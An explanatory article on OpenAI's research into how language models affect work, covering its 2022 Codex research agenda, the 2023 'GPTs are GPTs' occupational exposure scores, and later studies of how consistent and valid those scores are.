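# OpenAI's research program on language models and the labor market

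## The research program and its 2022 agenda

From about 2021 to 2023, a small policy research group at OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, studied how language models might change work. Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, which lets them write prose or computer code on request. The group's central members were Pamela Mishkin, Tyna Eloundou and Sam Manning.

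The program is known mainly for *GPTs are GPTs* (2023), which the three wrote with Daniel Rock of the University of Pennsylvania. The paper scores US occupations by their exposure, meaning the share of their tasks that a language model, alone or with added software, could do in half the time or less at equal quality. Researchers still use those scores widely. The group's research agenda, published in March 2022, is much less well known. It set out a different and in some ways more ambitious plan, which relied largely on experiments inside companies already using OpenAI's models.

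### Jobs as bundles of tasks

Both documents treat a job as a bundle of tasks, as labor economists usually do. A bookkeeper, for example, enters figures, chases late payments and explains the accounts to the owner, and a machine might take over only the first task. O*NET, the US Department of Labor's database of occupations, lists the tasks in each occupation, so researchers can rate tasks separately and then add up the ratings.

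A technology substitutes for labor when it does a task in the worker's place, and complements labor when it makes the worker's own effort more valuable. One tool can do both within a single job. The effect on pay and hiring depends on the balance between the two and on how much more customers buy once the product gets cheaper. Technology can also create new tasks for workers, which the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo call the reinstatement effect.

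Before 2022, the best-known estimate of how much work machines might take over came from Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne, who rated whole occupations and judged 47% of US employment susceptible to automation. Erik Brynjolfsson, Tom Mitchell and Daniel Rock instead rated individual tasks for "suitability for machine learning", and found that most occupations include some suitable tasks but few, if any, consist entirely of them. Neither study forecast job losses, and both came before models that could write usable code from a plain-English request.

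### Beginnings in 2021

There is little record of the program in 2021. The earliest economic work clearly tied to it is an appendix to *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, July 2021), the technical paper that introduced Codex, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 model trained further on public code. The paper's several dozen authors include Mishkin but not Eloundou or Manning.

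In the appendix, the authors say Codex might lower the cost of software somewhat, but they point out, citing O*NET, that making software also involves conferring with colleagues, writing design specifications and upgrading existing systems. Even a perfectly accurate model would not bring the labor cost of writing code to zero, because someone would still have to phrase the request precisely and check the output. They also say programmers might produce more and sloppier code, which would look like efficiency while moving the hours into review and testing. They mostly decline to guess who would gain or lose. However, they note survey evidence that women are better represented in data analysis, a common use of Python, the language at which Codex was strongest. They say women might therefore feel the effects more, for better or worse.

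The 2022 agenda carried over a plan from Chen and colleagues, who said that OpenAI would support research on Codex's effects and hoped for experiments on real job performance "across teams and across firms".

Mishkin had joined by March 2021, since she calls OpenAI "my employer" in The Pudding's *Nothing Breaks Like A.I. Heart* (2021), an essay she wrote with GPT-3's help. She had done economic policy research at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, according to her personal page, *Pamela Fine Mishkin*. The start dates of Eloundou and Manning are less clear. The March 2022 agenda lists Eloundou under OpenAI and Manning under OpenResearch, a nonprofit, although GovAI's profile *Sam Manning* records that he also did research at OpenAI.

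Manning, the agenda's joint lead author, came from OpenResearch, a nonprofit that is legally separate from OpenAI but has close ties to it. Sam Altman, now OpenAI's chief executive, announced it in *YC Research* (Altman, 2015) as a new lab of the startup investor Y Combinator and pledged $10 million of his own money to start it. It took its present name in 2020, and its *About us* page lists Altman as a board member. Its large project was a trial of unconditional cash, which gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month and a comparison group of 2,000 people $50. According to TechSpot, Altman reportedly contributed $14 million of the trial's $60 million and OpenAI $10 million. The San Francisco Chronicle (2024) also reports that OpenAI funded the study and that OpenResearch is not part of OpenAI. Manning's profile mentions work on a guaranteed-income trial, presumably this one.

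### Why Codex, and what to measure

Manning and Mishkin, who contributed equally, published *A Research Agenda for Assessing the Economic Impacts of Code Generation Models* on 3 March 2022 with Eloundou, Gillian Hadfield of the University of Toronto and Emily Eisner of the University of California, Berkeley. The acknowledgments list Brynjolfsson and Rock among the economists thanked for discussions.

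They chose Codex as a test case for language models in general, mainly for reasons other than its skill. On a set of 164 programming problems, each with automatic tests of whether the code worked, Codex had solved 28.8% at the first attempt, while GPT-3 had solved none. Given a hundred attempts at each problem, Codex produced at least one working answer for 70.2%. But Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues (2022) found in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* that Codex struggled when a request involved four or more interrelated variables, and did best when the whole problem fitted into a single function or module.

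Codex had the advantage that programmers were already using it through GitHub Copilot, a tool that suggests code as they type. OpenAI decided who got access and for what, which gave it roughly the control an experimenter needs. Software is also used to make many other products, so an effect on coding could spread. The economists Brynjolfsson, Seth Benzell and Rock had warned against projecting AI's effects from past productivity trends and advised studying existing technologies.

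The agenda divides its six outcomes into three direct and three indirect ones, because studying prices, for example, first requires knowing what happened to productivity.

| Outcome | One of the questions | One of the proposed studies |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity (direct) | Which firms, workers and uses gain the most? | Give the model to randomly chosen workers, teams or firms |
| Employment (direct) | Which coding tasks does Codex take over, and where does that labor go? | Watch job postings for skills that go with Codex |
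| Skills (direct) | What do learners pick up when a coding course includes Codex? | Collect qualitative data from coding courses |
| Consumer prices (indirect) | Do adopting firms charge less? | Develop a framework for measuring the effect |
| Competition between firms (indirect) | When might adoption raise the risk of harmful monopolies? | Identify which kinds of firm grow faster with Codex |
| Inequality (indirect) | How does demand for labor shift across incomes and skills? | Compare firms that adopt Codex with firms that do not, and follow their wages |

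For each indirect outcome, the agenda proposes developing "an empirical framework", which implies that nobody yet knew how to measure it. The employment questions are more specific. One concern was that Codex would reduce demand for entry-level coders while raising it for senior engineers and managers, and the agenda called for estimating in advance how this shift would affect wages and careers. The effect on skills was uncertain, because the model's suggestions might help people learn or might leave them with little reason to remember anything.

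### Economic harm as a safety problem

The agenda's first argument for this research is about AI safety, a field that at the time dealt mostly with accidents and misuse. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and co-authors, had already named the prediction of economic and social consequences as an important question related to the safety problems it covered. Manning and colleagues make that question part of AI safety. They use the term "socio-economic safety" for the potential effects of powerful AI systems on people and society as those systems interact with existing economic, social and political institutions.

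The 2022 agenda argues for studying the economic effects of Codex while they are still small, because methods and partnerships for measuring such effects take time to build. In its assessment, Codex as it stood did not threaten large-scale disruption, but a later model might. Losing a job lowers people's earnings for years, worsens their physical and mental health, strains their families, and harms their children's schooling. Sudden falls in the demand for labor can also unsettle whole societies, and the agenda cites research linking labor-saving machines to unrest in industrializing England.

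OpenAI was more concerned about the present in *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), a post it published the same day, with Eloundou and Mishkin among the authors. The post reports that the labor-market effects of current models "may be significant in absolute terms already". OpenAI had heard of large productivity gains in copywriting and summarizing, which sometimes contributed to job losses and sometimes to new jobs, but it acknowledged that "we lack a good understanding of the net effects".

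The safety argument is hard to fault as a case for doing research, but whether "safety" is the right word depends on which decisions the evidence could have changed. The agenda lists three kinds: deployment policy (whether, when and how a developer releases a system), system design, and public policy.

The word would have the most force in decisions about deployment, but the argument looks weakest there. OpenAI could stage a release, restrict a use or raise a price. But GitHub had opened a preview of Copilot in June 2021, nine months before the agenda came out, so findings about Codex could only have affected its successors, and a study that follows firms over several years reports long after the next model has shipped. The agenda also doesn't name any result that would have delayed a release, such as a number of jobs lost in particular occupations over a given period. With malware, engineers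 can at least say in advance what a failed test looks like. This is harder with displacement because it can happen when the product works as intended, and the same event that eliminates one person's job may give someone else cheaper software. A company that held back alone might also lose its customers to a competitor whose product caused the same displacement.

Mishkin and others tried to fit economic harm into ordinary safety procedure. Their July 2022 hazard analysis, of which she was a primary author, covers economic risks alongside technical, social and political ones. They assessed each hazard by its probability and severity, and also considered whether the harm would fall on one demographic group. This helps to rank the risks but doesn't establish how much harm would be too much.

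The agenda gives little detail on design decisions, though one can imagine an example. If experiments had shown that students stopped learning when Codex finished their code, OpenAI could have offered courses a version that explained code instead of completing it. Public policy is the most convincing of the three. Governments pay for retraining and income support and need to know who will want them. Evidence on which workers a coding model affects could stay useful after the model is obsolete, provided the next one affects similar people. On this reading, the agenda was a good plan for informing governments but much less helpful to a developer deciding whether to release a model.

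### Experiments, outside researchers and the call

The most common method in the agenda is random assignment. OpenAI and a partner company would give Codex to randomly chosen workers, teams or firms and withhold it from others for a time. Firms that adopt new technology early tend to differ from the rest to begin with, and a comparison without random assignment would mostly reflect those differences. Assigning Codex to individual workers can show whether they finish sooner, but measuring whether an employer then hires fewer people requires randomizing whole teams or firms, which takes many more participants. The researchers postponed studying Codex's effect on competition because they thought they would need a sample of several hundred firms to isolate it.

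Alongside the experiments, the agenda included slower research, such as long-run studies of how firms that adopt Codex change their production and the make-up of their teams, and a catalog of products built with Codex. Company-level data on AI was scarce in 2022, but OpenAI's customers could in principle supply some.

The 2022 agenda also called for outside researchers to do much of the work. It said AI developers should support external researchers "rather than conduct this research exclusively in-house", and its criteria for choosing projects favored studies that outsiders would lead best and that would probably not happen without OpenAI's help. It justified this by the complexity of the questions. It did not mention the more obvious reason, that a company studying whether its own product puts people out of work has an interest in the answer. Outside leadership would only partly reduce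 this conflict of interest, because OpenAI would still select the collaborators and control access to the model.

OpenAI published a call for expressions of interest with the agenda. As the page now reads, OpenAI (2022) invites researchers at PhD level, including doctoral students, and judges them on their background, their reasons for wanting to work with OpenAI and the relevance of their questions to real decisions. Researchers might get a connection to a wider group of researchers, an invitation to red-teaming exercises (organized attempts to make a model misbehave) or credits for using the models, but the list includes no cash or usage data. OpenAI also hoped to introduce researchers to companies that build on the models "down the line", which would have been the most valuable benefit for an economist hoping to randomize Codex across firms. Customers could offer to take part through a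 separate form.

These may not be the original terms. The page is dated 3 March 2022 but mentions ChatGPT, which OpenAI released that November, so someone revised it later. *Will OpenAI's code generation model revolutionize labor?* (Bellassai, 30 March 2022) describes a call about Codex alone. It also quotes a sentence, since removed, in which OpenAI said it did not expect Codex's capabilities at the time to threaten large-scale disruption.

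No published study is known to have come out of the call, though some may have, since a grant of credits could easily go unnoticed in a paper's acknowledgments. OpenAI issued another public invitation in 2026 with the Economic Research Exchange, a program for outside economists.

The program's next publication grew from a more modest proposal on employment in the agenda, which was to develop "better benchmark datasets that map job tasks to model capabilities". Of the proposals, this is the closest to what Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock did in the 2023 paper. It required only a list of tasks, which O*NET already supplied, and people or a model to judge them, so there was no need for partner firms or a lottery.

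## The 2023 paper: how it measured exposure and what it found

Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock took their list of tasks from version 27.2 of O*NET, which covers 1,016 occupations. The database has 19,265 tasks, each tied to one occupation, and 2,087 "detailed work activities", which are more general and can belong to several occupations. The same activity can involve different work in different occupations. *GPTs are GPTs* gives the example of carrying out sales or other financial transactions, which a casino cashier does in person and an online merchant does entirely at a computer.

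### The rubric

Raters judged whether a model could cut the time needed for each task or activity by at least half at equal quality. Quality counted as equal if the recipient of the work would not notice or care that a model had helped. "GPTs are GPTs" calls the 50% threshold "somewhat arbitrary". The researchers chose it because raters would find it easy to apply, and set it fairly high because they guessed that real savings would fall short of the estimates.

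The rubric assumes a worker of average expertise who has a laptop and the usual software, but no other physical tools beyond those the task mentions. It also assumes access to OpenAI's most powerful language model, with limits that now look dated. The model takes in and produces only text, handles about 2,000 words of context, and has no facts from the past year unless the user supplies them.

| Label | When it applies | Example from the rubric |
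|---|---|---|
| E0 | The model would not halve the time | Inspectors and testers repairing equipment to correct defects |
| E1 | The model alone would halve the time | Computer scientists applying theoretical expertise to create new technology |
| E2 | The model would halve the time only with further software, which is "easy to imagine" | Negotiating purchases or contracts |
| E3 | The model would save significant time if it could also handle images | Reading text from PDFs (a kind of task, as E3 has no worked example) |

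The authors used E3 only to make the labeling easier, and merged it into E2 for every analysis.

Some of these examples are generous. A chatbot of early 2023 could explain a theory to a computer scientist, but it probably didn't halve the time needed to invent something using that theory. E2 also covers more than missing software. The rubric assigns E2 to an allergist prescribing medication because a person still has to make the final decision, which more software would not obviously change.

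The authors labeled the activities that clearly required strength or dexterity. The rest went to annotators who had reviewed the output of GPT-3 and its successors for OpenAI's alignment work, which trains models to do what users intend. These annotators also labeled some tasks directly, including those with no linked activity. They knew the models well but, as the authors acknowledge, mostly did not know which occupations an activity belonged to.

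Separately, an early version of GPT-4 labeled every task, paired with its occupation. The researchers had slightly adjusted its rubric to make its answers better match a sample of human labels, so GPT-4 is not a fully independent check on the human raters. The researchers treat the human labels as their main results, though they regard neither set as the truth.

### Alpha, beta and zeta

Each occupation gets three scores, which differ only in how much an E2 task counts:

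- alpha = E1
- beta = E1 + 0.5 × E2
- zeta = E1 + E2

Here E1 and E2 are the shares of the occupation's tasks with those labels. Alpha is meant as a lower bound on exposure and zeta as an upper bound. Beta gives E2 half weight because E2 tasks need extra investment before anyone saves time on them. Some results weight tasks that O*NET calls "core" twice as heavily as "supplemental" ones, and others weight all tasks equally.

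An imaginary occupation has ten equally weighted tasks, of which two are E1, four are E2 and four are E0. Its alpha is 0.2, its beta is 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4, and its zeta is 0.6. The table compares it with two others.

| Ten equal tasks | Alpha | Beta | Zeta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 E1, 4 E2, 4 E0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 10 E2 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 5 E1, 5 E0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

An occupation with half its tasks rated E1 and the rest unexposed has a beta of 0.5, and so does one with all its tasks rated E2, though a chatbot alone would halve the time for half the tasks in the first and none in the second. People often loosely describe a beta of 0.5 as "half the tasks exposed", as the paper's abstract does. It actually means that at least half the tasks are E1 or E2. An occupation with six E2 tasks out of ten has a beta of only 0.3, even though most of its tasks are exposed in some sense.

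The half weight on E2 has a large effect on how many people count as exposed. In *Who Counts as Exposed?*, Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026) used GPT-4's original labels to recalculate the number of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5. The count was 5.5 million with no weight on E2, 10.5 million with a quarter weight, 36.2 million with half weight, and 74.1 million with full weight.

Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right weight, because the weight expresses how much unrealized potential should count. This seems right for the 2023 paper, which does not predict when the software will arrive. But a researcher forecasting exposure in a particular year could check how often the imagined software had appeared by then, which would make the weight partly empirical.

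### How far people and GPT-4 agreed

In *GPTs are GPTs*, the human raters and GPT-4 agreed on whether a task was E1 for 80.8% of tasks, but the correlation between their labels was only 0.22. Both rarely chose E1 (15% of tasks for the humans and 14% for GPT-4), so they would have agreed about 75% of the time even if each had assigned its E1 labels at random. These figures imply that their E1 labels overlapped on only about five of every 100 tasks.

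For zeta, which measures whether a task is exposed at all, agreement was 82.1%. This is barely higher than for alpha, but chance alone would produce only about 50%, and the correlation was 0.65. For beta, agreement was 65.6%, and the correlation was 0.59, which is between the correlations for alpha and zeta. The people and the model mostly agreed about which tasks language models could eventually speed up. They agreed much less about which ones a chatbot could already speed up by itself, and alpha depends entirely on that judgment.

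GPT-4's labels also changed with the wording of the rubric. Its average beta across 750 occupations fell from 0.33 to 0.26 under a slightly different version. The researchers did not rigorously study the disagreements between humans and GPT-4, but they noticed several kinds of task that raters tended to have trouble rating. Using a language model for some, such as negotiations, would require many people to change their habits. Others, such as counseling, have a rule or norm that favors human judgment, and for a few, such as making reservations, good software already exists.

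Averaging over an occupation's tasks cancels some of this noise, and the paper's plots of beta by occupation show the human and GPT-4 ratings rising together. But the top of the ranking still depends on the rater. By alpha, the human raters' five most exposed occupations were interpreters and translators, survey researchers, creative writers, animal scientists and public relations specialists. GPT-4's five were mathematicians, correspondence clerks, blockchain engineers, court reporters and proofreaders. By zeta, the humans rated 15 occupations as fully exposed and GPT-4 rated 86.

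### The headline figures

The most quoted results use beta. About 80% of US workers are in occupations with a beta of at least 0.1, and about 19% are in occupations with a beta of at least 0.5. These were the only two percentages in the abstract when OpenAI posted *GPTs are GPTs* on 17 March 2023.

The abstract of the August 2023 revision also gives figures for tasks. About 15% of all tasks are exposed to the model alone, and between 47% and 56% are exposed when software built on the model is included. The 47% figure comes from the human raters and the 56% figure from GPT-4, so the range doesn't measure statistical uncertainty.

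*GPTs are GPTs* appeared in a shorter version in *Science* in June 2024. According to the abstract of that version, roughly 1.8% of jobs could have over half their tasks affected by language models with simple interfaces, and just over 46% could when current and likely future software is also counted. These figures correspond to alpha and zeta. The abstract leaves out beta, the measure behind the earlier 19% figure, so the different numbers don't mean that exposure more than doubled or nearly vanished in a year.

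| Measure | Workers past the halfway mark, 2023 | Occupations past the halfway mark, 2023 | Jobs past the halfway mark, *Science*, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | 3% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Beta | 19% | 21.6% | not in the abstract |
| Zeta | up to 49% | 47.3% | just over 46% |

The 2024 figures are slightly lower than the 2023 ones, whether "jobs" means workers or occupations. The abstract doesn't include a reason for the difference, which is small compared with the gap between alpha and zeta.

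None of these numbers is a forecast of job losses, although readers have often treated them as one. Tech Brew (2024) said the *Science* results showed which jobs were most exposed to "risks of future job loss", but the same article quotes the authors' view that it may be impossible to know in advance whether language models will augment or automate a job.

### Which jobs are exposed

Exposure tends to rise with pay. O*NET sorts occupations into five "job zones" by how much education, experience and training they require, and median income rises from about $30,000 in the first zone to over $80,000 in the fifth. The share of workers in occupations with a beta above 0.5 is 0% in the first zone (which includes dishwashers), 6% in the second and 11% in the third. It rises to 35% in the fourth, which includes graphic designers and database administrators, then falls to 26% in the fifth, which includes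 lawyers and pharmacists.

The pattern is similar for education. Jobs that typically require a bachelor's degree have an average beta of 0.47 on the human labels, compared with 0.10 for those requiring no formal credential. Jobs that people enter through an apprenticeship average 0.04.

The wage result surprised Rock, who told Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's own publication, that people had previously thought lower-paid work, such as clerical jobs, was more exposed to automation. The result also sets the paper apart from Frey and Osborne's earlier estimates. When the authors compared their scores with several older measures at once, the new scores rose with suitability for machine learning, fell slightly with Frey and Osborne's automation risk, and fell more clearly with measures of routine manual work and exposure to robots. Together with wages, the older measures accounted for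 roughly 60% to 70% of the variation in the new scores.

Neither the human raters nor GPT-4 found any exposed tasks in 34 occupations, including short-order cooks, stonemasons, motorcycle mechanics, roof bolters in mines, and athletes. This follows fairly directly from the rubric, which is written for a model with no body.

"GPTs are GPTs" also estimates how an occupation's exposure varies with the importance of different skills. It scales the importance of each skill from 0 to 1 and estimates all the skills' effects together. An occupation where programming matters most has a predicted beta 0.62 higher than one where it matters least, if the other skills are equally important in both. The difference is 0.47 for writing, −0.23 for science and −0.20 for critical thinking.

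Scientists can still be highly exposed despite this result. Animal scientists are among the human raters' top five, and Tech Brew names "scientists and researchers" as the most exposed group in the *Science* version. Many scientists write and program a great deal, which raises their scores. Among occupations that are alike in writing, programming and the other skills, those that rely more on science score lower, perhaps because more of their work happens in a laboratory or in the field.

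The scores don't account for how long each task takes, so writing an occasional report can count as much as a task done all day. Weighting tasks by O*NET's importance ratings made little difference to the findings, though the authors acknowledge that ignoring importance produces some odd results, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. *Estimating time spent on work tasks* (2026) repeated the skills analysis with newer exposure measures for 858 occupations. Weighting tasks by estimated time left the ranking of skills essentially unchanged.

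Data processing and hospitals have high exposure, while manufacturing, agriculture and mining have low exposure. An industry's exposure is only weakly related to its productivity growth since 2012. "GPTs are GPTs" describes this as mildly encouraging. If exposure had been concentrated in industries that were already improving quickly, language models might have widened the gap between them and slow-improving services such as education. Costs in those services tend to rise because their wages have to keep up with wages elsewhere.

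### Are language models a general-purpose technology?

The title is a pun in which the first "GPTs" are generative pre-trained transformers, the kind of model behind ChatGPT, and the second are general-purpose technologies, such as printing and the steam engine. Economists usually require such a technology to keep improving, spread throughout the economy, and prompt further inventions that make it more useful. Electric power is a standard example, since factories gained the most from it only after they rearranged their machinery around separate motors.

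The paper's labels describe one moment, so they can't show whether language models are improving. For evidence of improvement, the paper relies on other research and on the jump in exam scores from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. The claim that models are improving has held up very well. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms alone halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight months through 2024.

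The data are most useful for showing how widely exposure is spread. The raters found some exposure in most occupations, at every wage level and in nearly every industry, not just among programmers and writers. This is good evidence that language models could be useful almost everywhere. But the test concerns actual use, which the authors say they did not study systematically. They mention only some early commercial surveys.

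Two years later, Baily and colleagues judged this the hardest of the three tests to pass. About 9% of US firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI of any kind to produce goods or services, and only about 4% of job postings mentioned AI skills. Use by individuals was much more common, with 40% of Americans aged 18 to 64 in one survey using generative AI.

As evidence that language models lead to further inventions, "GPTs are GPTs" cites the gap between alpha, which counts exposure to the model alone, and zeta, which also counts software built on the model in full. Including that software raises average exposure across tasks by 0.32 on the human labels and by 0.42 on GPT-4's. The paper concludes that such software could matter more than twice as much as the model alone. However, an E2 label means only that a rater could easily imagine a useful program, whether or not anyone had built it.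 The gap therefore measures how much room the raters saw for new inventions and can't show that language models actually prompt them. The human raters also worked on OpenAI's models, so they may have found useful software easier to imagine than most people would.

Some of the gap has also closed because the product itself improved, which belongs under the first test, not the third. The 2023 paper counted E2 software as further invention, and its rubric's examples include tools that summarize documents longer than 2,000 words or fetch current facts from the internet. General chatbots now do both. When Mouchel and colleagues rewrote the rubric for 2026, they gave the standalone system web browsing and access to ordinary office software.

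Inventions that already exist provide better evidence on the third test. The 2023 paper mentions a few, including GitHub Copilot and Casetext's legal research tool. Baily and colleagues found many more, including a model that converts medical notes into a standard format and an interface that helps control-room operators balance an electrical grid. They concluded that the case for generative AI as a general-purpose technology was "compelling", mainly because of such inventions and the technology's continued improvement. Calvino, Haerle and Liu were a little more cautious in their 2025 OECD working paper, *Is generative AI a General Purpose Technology?*, where they wrote that generative AI "appears to exhibit" all three characteristics.

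The title's claim has held up well, but mostly because of evidence that others gathered later. The 2023 scores support one part of it, that potential uses are spread widely across the economy.

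## Later tests of the exposure scores, 2025–2026

Eloundou, Manning, Mishkin and Rock warned that their annotators were unfamiliar with the jobs and that GPT-4 was sensitive to wording. Their more basic concern was that an occupation may not break down fully into tasks, since a job can require skills that nobody writes down. They wrote that if a task list misrepresents how people work, "our exposure analysis would largely be invalidated".

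Later users of the scores have not always repeated these warnings. Lund, Euyang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Exposure Scores*, describe policy studies that use the 2023 scores to assess which workers need protection or which regions are at risk, although the scores measure only whether a model could save time on a task. The scores also rely on O*NET, which describes American jobs, so a researcher studying the United Kingdom had to match US occupation codes to British ones and assume that the jobs were equivalent. Lund and colleagues examine only a selection of studies, so they can show that these problems occur but not how often.

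### Do different raters give the same scores?

Many later studies use GPT-4's ratings and leave out the human ones. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* (2026), for example, does this when it compares AI exposure with working conditions. It therefore matters whether another model would have given similar ratings.

*How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?* (Yin, Vu and Persico, 2026) applied the 2023 rubric to identical task descriptions using three newer models: OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5. Average exposure ranged from 14% to 51%, and agreement on the tasks was as low as 57%. Scores for some occupations varied widely between models. According to the Financial Times' *Who decides which jobs AI will take?*, economists were 10% exposed in GPT-4's ratings, just over 50% in GPT-5's and 80% in Claude's.

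Progress in AI could explain why newer models rate jobs as more exposed than GPT-4 did, but not why the scores from Gemini 2.5 and Claude 4.5, both released in 2025, were at opposite extremes. The scores differed most for supervisors and for jobs that mix mental and physical work. Claude rated many managers as highly exposed and Gemini rated the same jobs very low, so the two models probably applied the rubric differently to management work.

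Accounts of the study differ on what the range from 14% to 51% measures. Northwestern University's *Should AI Be Measuring AI?* describes it as the share of the average job's tasks. Yin, in IZA World of Labor's *Workers deserve more honest estimates of AI job risk* (2026), describes it as the share of occupations with "high direct exposure". The figures are probably averages of alpha, the score that counts only what a model can do alone. GPT-4's rate of E1 labels in 2023 was 14%, which matches the bottom of the range. Its average beta was about a third, which is too high to fit the Financial Times's report that GPT-5's ratings were about twice GPT-4's and that Claude's were the highest of all. Doubling a third would put GPT-5 well above Claude's 51%. If this is right, the models' ratings differ mainly on what a chatbot can do without extra software, as the ratings by GPT-4 and humans did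 in 2023.

This would also help explain a later result that seems to contradict the first. Yin told Northwestern that the models' rankings of jobs "barely correlate", but Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, found correlations above 0.88 among ratings from the same four models. Both could be true if the second set of scores also includes credit for E2 tasks.

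The choice of rater can change estimates of AI's effect on jobs. Yin and colleagues found that estimates for individual workers varied 2.4-fold depending on the model. At county level, the estimated effect on employment went from significantly negative to positive. The positive estimate was not statistically significant, so it is weak evidence that the effect is positive.

Ogut and Yin got more consistent results from US census survey data covering 2015 to 2024, with 8.9 million observations. All four models' scores gave a significant negative estimate for employment after 2022. In these data, the estimate depended more on which years were included than on which language model produced the scores. When the researchers combined the scores with an older exposure index and left out the pandemic years, it went from −0.239 to an insignificant 0.042.

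Yin and colleagues also object to the method, which they call circular because "the technology being studied serves as the instrument that measures its own reach". They say researchers can't update the scores just by giving the old rubric to a new model, and they recommend reporting results from several models. The charge of circularity is fair for GPT-4's labels but doesn't apply in the same way to the human ones. A model's estimate of what AI can do might still be accurate, but comparing several models only shows whether they agree, and they could all make the same mistake. Checking their accuracy requires outside evidence, such as records of what people use AI for.

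Mouchel, Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Jobs' AI Exposure Should Be Measured from Evidence, Not Model Priors*, compared models' exposure labels with and without supporting evidence. Without it, more than 20% of labels changed when the researchers changed only the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. When the researchers gave the models news articles, research abstracts and descriptions of each workplace, along with instructions for reasoning through the task, fewer than 1.6% of labels changed. The new scores also correlated more strongly with a measure of how people use Claude, by 3.5% to 9.2% depending on the model. This gain is modest, and the usage measure is partly built on beta.

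Even perfectly consistent ratings would not settle how much an E2 task should count. For their November 2026 index, Mouchel and colleagues had seven models re-rate every O*NET task under their 2026 rubric, then adjusted the results to fit Claude usage. The new index counts fewer exposed workers than the 2023 scores do if E2 tasks get half weight but more if they get no weight, so someone could use the same ratings to report either a rise or a fall in exposure.

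### Office work and manual work

*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (Moreira Tomei and Klein Teeselink, 2026) offers some evidence that language models can rate tasks consistently. Its measure, first posted in May 2026, concerns reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by rewarding successful attempts. The rater gives zero to any task that needs a physical body and grades the rest from 1 to 10 on eight features, including how easily someone could verify the result and whether software could simulate the setting. The average is then rescaled to a score from 0 to 100, so a task averaging 5.5 scores 50.

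Because Yin and colleagues had found disagreements, the researchers repeated the ratings with two more models. The occupation scores correlated at about 0.97 with those from the main model, and the scores for individual tasks at between 0.87 and 0.90, which shows that disagreement on the scale of the earlier study isn't inevitable. But about 44% of tasks scored zero because they were physical, and the models nearly always agreed on which ones those were, so part of the high correlation comes from an easy distinction. The models were also newer than those in the earlier study, so the rubric may not be the only reason they agreed more.

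The easy distinction between tasks that need a body and tasks that don't also affects how the new measure compares with the 2023 scores. The table gives the correlations between the two across occupations, first for all tasks and then for only the tasks that don't need a body.

| 2023 score | All tasks | Non-physical tasks only |
|---|---|---|
| Alpha, GPT-4 labels | 0.576 | 0.549 |
| Beta, GPT-4 labels | 0.912 | 0.379 |
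| Zeta, GPT-4 labels | 0.888 | 0.005 |
| Beta, human labels | 0.854 | −0.102 |

Removing the physical tasks should lower the correlation somewhat, since it leaves less variation for any two measures to share, but the correlation with human-rated beta disappears. Both measures give dishwashers and stonemasons low exposure scores, which accounts for much of the 0.91 correlation. Their scores for desk work match much less closely. Musicians and chief executives score high on beta but low on the new measure, because their results are hard to grade and their work is hard to simulate. Power plant operators score low on beta because they write little, but high on the new measure because their instruments give quick, checkable feedback.

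A high correlation between two exposure measures is therefore poor evidence that either one distinguishes between office jobs. This does not mean that beta is wrong, because saving a worker time is different from training a machine to do the task.

*Do AI Occupational-Exposure Scores Measure AI?* (Rai, 2026) makes a broader version of this criticism. Across 773 occupations, the GPT-4 scores correlated at 0.70 with an index of cognitive ability and at −0.83 with an index of manual ability. More exposed jobs pay better, but Rai found that they pay less after controlling for cognitive content. Rai concludes that the scores are largely a relabeled measure of cognitive work.

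Ogut and Yin found a similar pattern and treat it as a sign that their combined exposure score is valid. They summarized 232 O*NET characteristics of occupations in a single number, without using any AI ratings, and it had a correlation of 0.87 with the score. Their reading seems better for the question the 2023 paper asked, since language models work with text and a score that ignored cognitive work would be a bad one. But Rai's objection is serious for studies of employment. Anything that affects office jobs more than manual ones, such as a rise in interest rates or the spread of remote work, can look like an effect of AI when researchers compare occupations by beta.

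### Do people use AI for the tasks with high scores?

In *Labor Market Impacts of AI* (March 2026), Anthropic compared the 2023 scores with usage records for its model, Claude. Tasks with a beta of 1, meaning that a model alone could halve the time they take, accounted for 68% of Claude usage, and tasks with a beta of 0 accounted for 3%. Only about 15% of tasks in the 2023 paper were in the top category and roughly half were in the bottom one, so usage is heavily concentrated in the tasks that raters scored as most exposed.

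This is the best evidence that the scores capture something real, but part of the result was almost guaranteed, because chatbots cannot do physical work such as bricklaying and people mostly use them for tasks they can do. Claude's users also do a lot of programming, so a few coding tasks may account for much of the 68%. Some tasks with high scores also showed no use. Authorizing drug refills, for example, was rated fully exposed in 2023, but Anthropic had not seen anyone use Claude for it.

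The match is looser across whole occupations. Ogut and Yin compared their combined score with a 2024 survey that asked workers whether they used AI on the job, and found a correlation of only 0.28 across 333 occupations. The Financial Times reports that GPT-4's ratings came closest to measured usage, although it was the oldest of the four models in Yin's study. The newspaper also suggests that the newer models' ratings may fit usage a few years from now.

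Anthropic later built an index called "observed exposure", which is not independent of beta. A task counts only if Claude users do it often enough for work and its beta is at least 0.5. Automated uses get full weight, and uses that assist a person get half. A task that GPT-4 had labeled E0 would still score zero even if thousands of people started using Claude for it. Agreement between beta and observed exposure therefore comes partly from the use of beta to build the index. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* similarly does not accept a hybrid score of this kind as independent evidence of adoption. The 68% and 3% figures don't have this problem, since they come from usage before the beta filter is applied.

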